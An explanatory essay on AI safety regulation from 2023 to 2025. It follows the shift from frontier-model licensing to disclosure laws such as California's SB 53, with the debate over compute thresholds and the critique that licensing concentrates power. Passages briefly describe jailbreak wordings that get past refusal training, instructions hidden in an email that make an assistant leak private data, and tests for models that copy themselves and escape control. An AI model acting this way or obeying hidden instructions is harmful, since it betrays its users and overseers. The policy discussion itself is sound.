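# The shift of AI safety advocacy from licensing to transparency, 2023 to 2025

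## What is the difference between licensing an AI model and requiring disclosure about it?

AI safety advocacy tries to get governments to guard against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Non-profit groups, academic researchers and a few legislators do most of this work, and the companies that build the most capable systems have joined them on some questions. Between 2023 and 2025, the laws these advocates asked for shifted from licensing to transparency requirements.

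In 2023 many safety advocates and some AI companies asked governments to license the most capable AI models, so that nobody could release one (or, in some versions, train one) without official permission. The most prominent US proposal of 2024, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have given developers a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm (a duty of care), but would not have required them to get permission. By 2025 the same groups mostly backed disclosure laws, which require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents but don't set a safety standard for their models.

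A licensing law gives a public authority the final decision on whether a model is released, while a disclosure law leaves that decision to the company and lets the public read some of its reasons. Both can involve much the same tests and paperwork.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Both kinds of law apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" is deliberate, because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it, and sometimes not even then.

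The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for treating the most capable AI models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can spread beyond their developer's control. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. No regulator can recall a model once its weights are public, which is a large part of the case for requiring a check before release.

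"Could be dangerous" is a poor legal test, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. Lawmakers have instead used thresholds for compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule applies only to models above the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a specialized AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and in both of the California bills discussed below. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25, a tenth of that.

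The main reason to count operations, when the worry is what a model can do, is that regulators can get the number in time. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that already exists. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms.

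Defenders of using training compute as a stand-in for risk acknowledge that it is crude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Each year, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter, picking out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself settle which precautions a developer must take. A model above the threshold is covered by the law but is not necessarily dangerous, and the instruments below differ in who decides whether it is.

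### The ladder of instruments

Governments have many options between leaving developers alone and stopping them altogether. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who decides | When | If the developer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, on terms it wrote itself | Whenever it likes | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure | The developer decides about safety; the law fixes what it must publish | Before or at release | A penalty for missing or false statements, none for poor judgment |
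| Whistleblower protection | An employee decides whether to speak up | Before or after release | Officials may hear of it; the developer pays if it gags or punishes the employee |
| Incident reporting | The developer reports and officials read | After something has gone wrong | Officials learn of the failure; a penalty for silence |
| Third-party audit | An outside auditor judges whether the developer's claims are true or whether it followed its plan | Usually once a year | The auditor puts the failure on record |
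| Duty of care | The developer first, a court later | The duty applies before release; the lawsuit usually comes after | Damages, penalties or a court order |
| Blocking power | An official or a court, one model at a time | Before or after release | The state stops the release or pulls the model |
| Licensing | A public authority | Before release, sometimes before training | No permission, no release; the authority can also withdraw a license |
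| Moratorium | The government, for every developer at once | Before training | The case does not arise, because nobody may build the model |

The order is only rough, because a license that officials grant to anyone who fills in the form does less than a duty of care enforced by a determined attorney general. Smith (2024), who works on AI policy at the RAND Corporation and favors taking licensing seriously, warns in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that loopholes or a technically weak agency could leave critical gaps.

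Disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and audits get information to people outside the company. Anderljung and colleagues group these measures under regulatory visibility and treat penalties and licenses separately, as ways to secure compliance. A person can support both kinds of measure, and someone who eventually wants licensing has a good reason to ask for disclosure now, since an authority that knows little about the models cannot judge an application. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), is more skeptical of licensing and also favors gathering information first. The brief argues that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards, which could take years to set up, while incident reports and audits would let the government learn about risks without a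 drastic increase in its capacity.

Blocking power and licensing are easy to confuse because both let officials refuse a release. If the officials do nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under a licensing law. This difference matters a great deal when the agency is short of staff or the developer is in a hurry.

People have also used "licensing" loosely. Smith describes a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them, which could be a weaker requirement than asking permission. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks, uses "approval regulation" for a framework of licenses and certificates that clears a product before work on it goes ahead. Because approval takes the decision about whether to proceed away from the company, licensing in the strict sense means a rule that forbids training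 or releasing a covered model until a public authority gives permission, which it can later withdraw.

A licensing law can require that permission at several points. Smith separates the data center, the training run and the release. In his example, Microsoft might need a license for the data center, while OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Requiring permission to release a model resembles the rule for medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. Requiring permission during development is rarer in other industries, though Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. They consider requiring permission to train AI models because thieves can steal a model, and its developer can use it internally, before any release.

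### One model under three kinds of law

Suppose a company with two billion dollars in yearly revenue uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. Before release, its biologists test the model, and the results suggest, but do not establish, that it could help a person with modest training make a dangerous pathogen. The company's filters catch most, but not all, of the worrying questions, and a competitor plans to launch next month.

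In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues later found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia (*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, 2024). Their comparison doesn't show what later models add, but it does show that a frightening transcript is weak evidence of added risk until someone has checked what a reader could have found anyway. Both California bills exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere.

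The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is an example of a disclosure law. Before releasing a model, the company must have published a framework, meaning its plan for testing models and responding to what it finds, and it must follow that plan. By the time it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It may redact details to protect public safety, but it may not lie. It can release the model on the same day it publishes the summary if its framework allows it. If the framework ruled out the release, the attorney general can sue for up to one million dollars per violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release. Victims of an outbreak could still sue under any liability rules that already applied, because SB 53 leaves other law in place.

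**Duty of care.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, took this approach. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained. The company would have judged that risk itself, without needing government approval, though a court might later have disagreed. The court would have considered the quality of the company's safety plan, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the company investigated the danger. The biologists' worrying result would have been evidence in such a case.

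SB 1047 would have given the state some power to block a model through the courts, because the attorney general could have asked for an order against the company as well as for money. For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a first penalty could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million. Its weakness was timing, because the company would have had up to thirty days after first release to submit its signed statement of compliance. Unless an employee or someone else had raised the alarm earlier, the attorney general might well have learned of the problem only after the model was in use.

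Under a licensing law, the company files its test results with the authority and waits for a decision. Officials can repeat the tests, ask for better filters, limit access to approved laboratories, or refuse the license. Releasing the model without a license is an offense even if the model proves harmless, and the authority can withdraw a license if new dangers appear. If the law also covers training, officials would have reviewed the company's security against theft before the model was trained.

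Licensing cannot make the biology any clearer. Officials face the same ambiguous results, perhaps with less expertise, and Smith concedes that the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further, arguing that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict failures, a government certificate offers at most a false sense of security. That seems too strong, since reviewers with no launch date to meet add some value even when the tests are poor. But a licensing authority can still clear a dangerous model, or hold back a useful one for a year over information already on Wikipedia.

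The remaining instruments would change this example less. With only a voluntary commitment, the company could rewrite its promise the week before launch. Whistleblower protection would help a biologist who thought her managers were ignoring the result, and an auditor might notice that the company had skipped a step in its own plan. Incident reporting would apply only after something had gone wrong. A blocking power would let the state intervene if it found out in time. Under a moratorium, the company would never have trained the model.

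### Who asks for these laws

Four groups recur in this history. Safety advocates campaign for rules against catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three non-profits as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The AI companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The central figure among legislators is Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The critics include free-market economists, as well as academics such as Guha and colleagues who doubt that the proposals would work.

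Companies and non-profits need separate accounts, even for the periods when they asked for the same thing, because their motives may differ. A company that calls for licensing is also proposing terms for its own market, while a non-profit has no product to protect. AEI's commentator argues that established firms can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than start-ups can. He says economists were therefore less surprised than most when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, though he does not doubt that Altman's worries are genuine. If a company and a non-profit both stop asking for licenses in the same year, the company may have recalculated its interests while the non-profit concluded that there were not enough votes.

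The two groups are not always easy to separate. The 2023 white paper on frontier regulation had authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford, and at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It stated that the people listed as authors did not necessarily endorse all of it. In a summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledge the concern that the paper leans toward the companies' interests and call this suspicion "healthy."

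## Who asked for licensing in 2023, and what did they propose?

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the best-known request for licensing on 16 May 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, that March. Over the following year, researchers, two senators and an advocacy group made their own proposals. The proposals differed on what a license meant, which models would need one, and how soon.

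### The Senate hearing

According to the hearing transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), senators from both parties regretted that Congress had let social media platforms grow without effective rules, and they did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Dick Durbin, chairman of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

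In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability, with incentives for companies to comply. Registration can mean only telling the government that a model exists, so this wording allowed for a law much weaker than licensing. His spoken opening went further, saying that the government "might consider" "licensing and testing requirements". In the written testimony, he also wanted companies to test models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. A broad group of experts would keep the safety standards up to date, and policymakers would consider how to apply licensing worldwide.

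Altman made a firmer proposal under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license from a commission. He asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Graham then proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, so that a careless company might lose its business, and Altman agreed. Shortly afterwards John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Finally, he called for audits by experts independent of both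 the company and the agency.

This was licensing in the strict sense: officials could grant permission and withdraw it. It was stricter than anything in Altman's written statement, and its main feature came from Graham.

Altman wanted licenses for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for the models then on sale. He said that might take a long time. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses, and she pointed out that a rule for labeling AI-generated images would not need one. Altman agreed. The testimony doesn't settle what his motives were, because a skeptic can say his proposal committed OpenAI to little at the time, but a company at the front of the field would have been among the first to need a license.

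Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define the models that the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of abilities and, when pressed for examples, named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects below the licensing threshold would face lighter rules. His preference for abilities conflicts with his request to license development as well as release, because a company could not use a list of abilities to determine whether it needed permission to start training.

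Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, also favored a license. He gave Kennedy three proposals:

- a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines
- a nimble agency that would keep watching products after release and could recall them
- public money for research on making AI trustworthy

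Marcus told Hirono that a developer should have to make a safety case, an argument that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and that qualified outside scientists should check the case before the developer got a license. His example was Auto-GPT, which programmers outside OpenAI had built within weeks of the company's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. Auto-GPT could write code and use the internet by itself, and Marcus wanted reviewers to be satisfied that such software was secure before anyone released it.

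Marcus cared about how many people a product would reach, and gave the example of introducing something to a hundred million people. By that test, the chatbots of 2023 already needed review. He worried mostly about present harms, such as false accusations, bad medical advice and manipulated elections, and thought AGI might be fifty years away. He and Altman both wanted a licensing agency, but they disagreed about whether any existing product should need a license. Marcus also distrusted the companies more. In his written statement he complained that their preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and that OpenAI had endorsed independent audits before release but had not, as far as he knew, gone through one. At the same hearing, Altman listed independent audits among his company's practices.

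Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, dissented. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions and law enforcement, and none for the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help to build a desk or an airplane, and said safety rules apply to those products rather than to the wrench. She thought existing regulators could handle this, though when Graham pressed her on licenses she conceded that some tools might need one. In her written statement, she also said developers should have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on.

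Disclosure met little resistance at the hearing. Blumenthal's list of basic expectations began with companies testing their systems, disclosing known risks and giving independent researchers access. Altman called published scorecards for models "a great idea". IBM also supported disclosure but opposed regulating models as such, whereas the California disclosure law of 2025, which safety advocates supported, singles out the most capable models.

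The hearing left much of the difficult detail unsettled. Altman offered to send Senator Kennedy's office a longer list of dangerous abilities to test for, and he preferred to follow up with Senator Ossoff later instead of defining the threshold on the spot. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway.

### The white paper of July 2023

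Two months later Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became the standard reference for the idea. Two of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, so company staff helped make the case for regulation. The paper includes a disclaimer that authorship does not imply endorsement by the authors or their employers, so nobody can fairly cite it as OpenAI or Google policy.

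Most AI rules then in force or under discussion regulated uses, as Montgomery recommended, so *Frontier AI Regulation* had to answer her argument. Its first reason for disagreeing is that a model's abilities are hard to predict. A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Researchers had reported this for arithmetic with remainders, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute whether the jumps are real, and the paper discusses that dispute in an appendix. Other abilities and flaws come to light after release. Users found that a model solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step, and a model performs better with a calculator and a search engine. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that an odd string of characters made it malfunction. If nobody knows what a model can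 do, nobody knows which of its users to regulate, and rules for hospitals and power plants may not cover the person who causes harm.

The second reason is that safeguards fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the training. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's private data elsewhere. Developers can't detect some misuse from the model's output, because the same advertising copy can be useful to a company and harmful in the hands of a propagandist.

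Their third reason is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could make one. Similar models also appeared quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, by that December. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting Meta's LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work found that models made this way did not match the larger model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless.

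Fast copying supports early regulation, but it also weakens the case for licensing in a single country. If a competitor can match a restricted model within a year, refusing a license delays the capability by roughly a year, unless the competitor needs a license too. The paper's list of uncertainties covers part of this problem, including whether companies would move to places with looser rules and whether advanced models would keep requiring large resources. According to the paper, if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defenses.

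"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks for regulation: safety standards developed by experts from government, industry, universities and consumer groups; visibility for regulators into AI development; and a mechanism to make developers comply with the standards. It describes three options for compliance. The mildest is voluntary certification, which the paper says would probably be insufficient for frontier models. A stronger option is a supervisory authority that can demand information, name offenders publicly, impose fines and, in the worst cases, shut a company out of the market. The strongest is licensing.

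Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They agreed with Altman on this, but not with Marcus.

Where the conditions are met, a company would get and keep its license to release a model by showing that it complied with the safety standards. The authors think this might not be enough, and not only because of theft and internal use. Companies let paid testers work with models long before a public launch, and some models may never go on sale because the developer wants them only for producing inventions it can sell. A development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new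 training run. Besides experimental aircraft, the authors cite as a precedent the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires most laboratories that hold them to register, let officials check who has access, and submit to inspections. The authors also want the government to subsidize compliance for smaller firms.

Under the standards a licensing official would apply, developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably they can control it, bring in outside experts, and keep reassessing it after release, perhaps with a light check every three months. The results would put the model into one of four groups.

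| Assessed risk | Example given by Anderljung and colleagues | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, without new insights | Monitor it closely, for example for a year, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
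| Severe risks, with some safe uses | An assistant that can help make vaccines and, if unguarded, predict pathogens that escape them | Check who the users are, and limit what they can do with it |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release it, guard it against theft, and consider deleting it |

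A company could follow this scheme without a licensing requirement, and the safety frameworks that disclosure laws later required have a similar structure. A license would have changed who checks the sorting. The top and bottom rows are easy to judge. A regulator would be most useful in the second row, where the tests are inconclusive and the developer has a financial stake in the answer, but officials would also have the least evidence there. The paper acknowledges that evaluation methods were at an early stage and that standards for such models hardly existed.

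For that reason they warn against rushing. Premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology or hinder safety research, and a regulator without its own experts could come to depend on the companies it oversees. They also acknowledge that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies and that governments could abuse it. They suggest that governments could encourage standards and consider increasing visibility right away, but wait for further conditions to be met before using the stronger tools.

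The 2023 paper therefore already recommended much of the 2025 disclosure agenda as a first step. Later support for disclosure laws looks less like a reversal when compared with this paper than with Altman's answers to Graham. But the paper also said that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently and that governments would need to make developers comply with standards, which a disclosure law does not do.

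Licensing had other support that summer. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, calling for a licensing regime that would stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and ability, and require security guarantees before release. They also cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans backed a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and an April survey that put support at 70 percent. These polls show that people like the idea of prior approval, but they are weak evidence of what voters would accept once approval delayed a product or favored a large company.

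### The workshops of August 2023

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, recalls in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that it offered licensing as one item on a menu, but that the part of the AI policy world concerned with existential risk treated licensing as a "go-to policy recommendation for months". The paper does present licensing as one option, with conditions attached, and those conditions were easy to lose when people repeated the recommendation.

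In August 2023 she co-organized two workshops to clarify how a licensing regime, or something like it, could work. The participants concluded that licensing was, in her words, "not a feasible approach, at least at that time". She says this did not surprise her.

This evidence is important but thin. It is one organizer's account, in a footnote written 21 months later, in an essay that criticizes licensing as an example of excessive faith in top-down control. She does not say who attended or what persuaded them. The white paper, published only the month before the meeting, suggests a likely explanation. It listed what was missing: agreed standards, reliable tests, and officials who understood the technology. Each gap would make a license hard to administer, but none is an objection to licensing in principle. The phrase "at least at that time" fits this explanation. The participants could also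 have been thinking of Congress, which would have had to vote for a new agency. Advocates convinced that the tests were too poor would have had reason to work on better ones and return to licensing later, while those who had concluded that Congress would never agree would have had reason to look for a different bill.

Altman and Marcus had asked for licensing in May, and Matheny had also called for it before the white paper came out. Toner is therefore not quite right to credit the paper with introducing the approach, though it did give the idea a detailed form.

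### The framework, the design questions and a full bill

Licensing still had support in Congress after August. In September 2023, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a framework for AI legislation that included a licensing regime for advanced models. The two senators had run the May hearing, and they were backing an approach that the workshops had just judged unworkable. Their framework gave Congress an outline but left open what the licenses would cover and who would issue them.

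Smith set out those decisions in January 2024. He saw OpenAI's crisis the previous November, when the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, as a sign that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. His account of the decisions is more useful than his claim that experts agreed licensing could be appropriate for frontier models. That claim overstates the agreement, given the Stanford brief's doubts and the outcome of Toner's workshops.

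Lawmakers would first have to choose how many licenses to require. They could require one before development begins, with conditions that last through training and release. They could require a separate license for each stage, as in Smith's example of Microsoft and OpenAI. Or they could license only the release, but refuse permission if the developer had trained the model carelessly. This third design would give the agency the least work, and developers would still have a reason to be careful early on. But a refusal comes too late if someone has already stolen the model, which is why Smith wants requirements at every stage.

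As conditions of a license, Smith proposes secure facilities and hardware, limits on which employees can access the model, and programs to catch insiders who might leak it. Developers would have to test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterwards. Because testing can miss dangerous abilities, they might also have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

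Choosing an agency is hard because no existing department fits well. The Commerce Department was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, collecting the reports on large training runs that President Biden's executive order required, and had experience with export controls on chips. The Energy Department had the national laboratories, with their supercomputers and scientists, and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. A new body could concentrate on AI but would start without either department's resources or experience. Whichever agency Congress chose would need money and computers for its own experiments, and staff who understood machine learning, most of whom worked in industry and universities. Smith thinks speed may matter most, which is hard to reconcile with making every release wait for officials, and he does not say how long a review should take.

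The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy and research group in Washington, went furthest in turning the idea into draft legislation. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), published on 9 April, presents the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as a complete draft that any member of Congress could introduce in whole or in part. It combines permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) had announced the project a month earlier and linked it to part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI companies.

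Besides a license for each model, the bill included liability, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. Liability would let victims seek compensation where the permit system had failed. Hardware monitoring would help detect developers who never apply for a permit, since they still need a great many chips. The emergency powers drew criticism at once. Chilson said they would last six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That limits what officials could do on their own authority. It does less to stop political leaders from using control over AI for narrow ends, a danger Anderljung and colleagues had raised, because the president decides whether the powers continue.

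Politico Pro reported that the bill was "so far without any congressional sponsors", according to a forum post from the next day, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Draft bills often start without sponsors, so this is little evidence of how the idea fared later. In late April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which it said would establish testing requirements for advanced AI systems.

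## Why did critics say licensing would concentrate power, and who accepted the argument?

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023, and by the next day others in the industry were objecting that it would put AI in too few hands. This is the concentration critique, the objection that strict control of advanced AI would give too much power to a few companies or to the state. Some critics worry about competition between firms, while others worry about the surveillance that a license would need, or about a small group controlling a technology that nobody outside can inspect. People often treat these as one argument, but some are much stronger than others.

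### Would licenses shut out smaller firms?

BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) collected early reactions. Alex Ratner, a University of Washington professor who also runs Snorkel AI, agreed that the risks were serious but called Altman's argument self-serving. Training costs already limited large models mainly to companies such as OpenAI, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and he thought early regulation would lock in their lead and give them "state-regulated monopolies". Florian Douetteau, who runs the software firm Dataiku, approved of licensing but thought the process would have trouble keeping pace with innovation. Tim Sweeney of the games company Epic compared a license to write code with a license to speak, an objection that would rule out every license, however narrow, whether or not it concentrated power.

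Ratner's objection holds only if getting a license takes time and money, that burden is heavier for small firms, and the law covers the models small firms want to build. The first two are safe assumptions, but the third depends on the threshold. Toner and Fist pointed out in *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023) that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule aimed at them would exempt smaller developers. With a high threshold, a start-up spending $2 million on a model would not need a license, and a company spending $200 million could afford the lawyers to get one, so the main barrier to entry would be the price of chips.

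The threshold might not stay high, however. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in an appendix that a formula could lower it as algorithms improved. The law would then still cover dangerous models, but it would also cover smaller and smaller developers. Anderljung and colleagues also worried about "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually widen the list of abilities that count as dangerous. In addition, a six-month wait for a license would hurt a newcomer with one product more than it would hurt Google.

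Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, a response to Altman's proposal, argues that licensing alone cannot oversee large language models, especially if a high threshold limits it to the most capable ones. Lawmakers cannot satisfy both Ratner and Brookings by moving the threshold.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk at any threshold. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can increase the power of established firms even when the regulator has enough expertise, and said its designers should actively work against this. They suggested waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry, rotating staff, and giving many interest groups a part in writing the rules. These common remedies have a mixed record. A high threshold might make capture more likely, because the agency would deal with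 only a handful of companies, and those companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. An agency that only collects reports can be captured too, but companies have more to gain from capturing a licensing agency because it can refuse a competitor.

### What would enforcement require?

Less than four weeks after the hearing, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) published the best-known case that licensing could not work, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They point out that malicious developers won't apply for a license, so the government would have to find them, perhaps by making data centers report customers who use a great deal of computing. Because training costs keep falling, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller users to keep catching models of a given ability. Eventually they would need "increasingly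 draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation.

As evidence, they say the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for sixty days.

Falcon is weaker evidence than they suggest, because its training used at most about 6 × 10^23 operations by Heim and Koessler's figure for that chip. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned as one possible threshold. The trend in costs is better evidence. If costs fell as fast as they did for the image classifiers, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a little over four years, which fits their conclusion that a threshold would "at most, buy a few years of time".

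Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on their judgment that a delay of a few years is a small gain. Such a delay could prevent a great deal of harm if governments used it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended, or to fix vulnerable software. If nobody used the time, licensing would only postpone the problem.

A month later, on 10 July, Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, published the fullest statement of the critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard goes further on enforcement, arguing that limits on training compute are impossible to enforce because people can pool their machines over the internet. The chips that train AI models also run computer games, and he says more of this computing power was in use for games than for AI. Volunteers had already lent their computers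 to scientific projects such as Folding@Home. To stop volunteers from training a model the same way, governments would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, an expert on monitoring chips who co-wrote the 2023 white paper, who wrote that policing citizens' own computers would be ethically unacceptable.

This argument holds only if scattered home computers can train a frontier model, and in 2023 nobody had shown that they could. Toner and Fist noted that developers were training such models on tightly connected clusters of advanced chips in large data centers, which a small number of companies ran. A government could require those companies to check who their biggest customers were without monitoring personal computers. But Toner and Fist did not know how easily developers could switch to other hardware, and they warned that heavy rules on data centers might give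 developers a strong reason to. They also expected that strict rules tied to a compute threshold would tempt developers to count their compute in ways that kept them under it, much as a requirement that American banks report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments.

Howard also sets a very high standard for enforcement. He says that bombing data centers and monitoring every computer is the only way to "ensure" the compliance that the white paper wants. Few laws ensure compliance in that sense. A licensing law that most large developers obeyed and a few evaded might still reduce the risk, although it would do less against a hostile government, the evader that matters most. The international version of the objection has lasted better. In June 2026, Steven Koonin still argued in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, that governments can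 regulate uses of AI at home, but that traditional regulation is much weaker against development at the global frontier.

Changing the threshold would not remove the burden that licensing places on open release. Howard points out that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one, even if both were trained identically, because anyone can retrain the open one for a new purpose. If a license requires safeguards to stay in place after release, officials cannot grant it to a model whose weights are public. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this, and wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not making it open until that seemed sufficiently safe.

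Small firms and universities would bear much of this burden. A high threshold would exempt the models they train, but many of them build on open models from larger companies, and licensing could stop those companies from releasing them. Ratner's complaint, in this form, therefore applies even with a high threshold. This also answers the objection that licensing cannot both fail to stop people and stifle competition, because developers who obey the law would stop releasing models openly while thieves and secret projects carried on.

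### Howard's argument about power

Howard began his essay as a review of the white paper, and its authors gave him drafts. He thanks Shavit for helping him strengthen a critique of Shavit's own work, and Anderljung and colleagues thank Howard and Toner for their comments. So people close to the licensing proposal knew the concentration critique from the start, and some helped improve it.

His main argument is about power, and it has five steps:

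1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm.
2. The only way to make it safe is therefore to keep the public away from the model itself and offer a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than the customers of the service. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models faster.
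4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants to compete will need the full model. They will pay for their own training run, steal a model, or seek power in the companies and government departments that control it.
5. Society then splits into people who have the technology and people who don't, and history suggests that only violence closes a gap that large.

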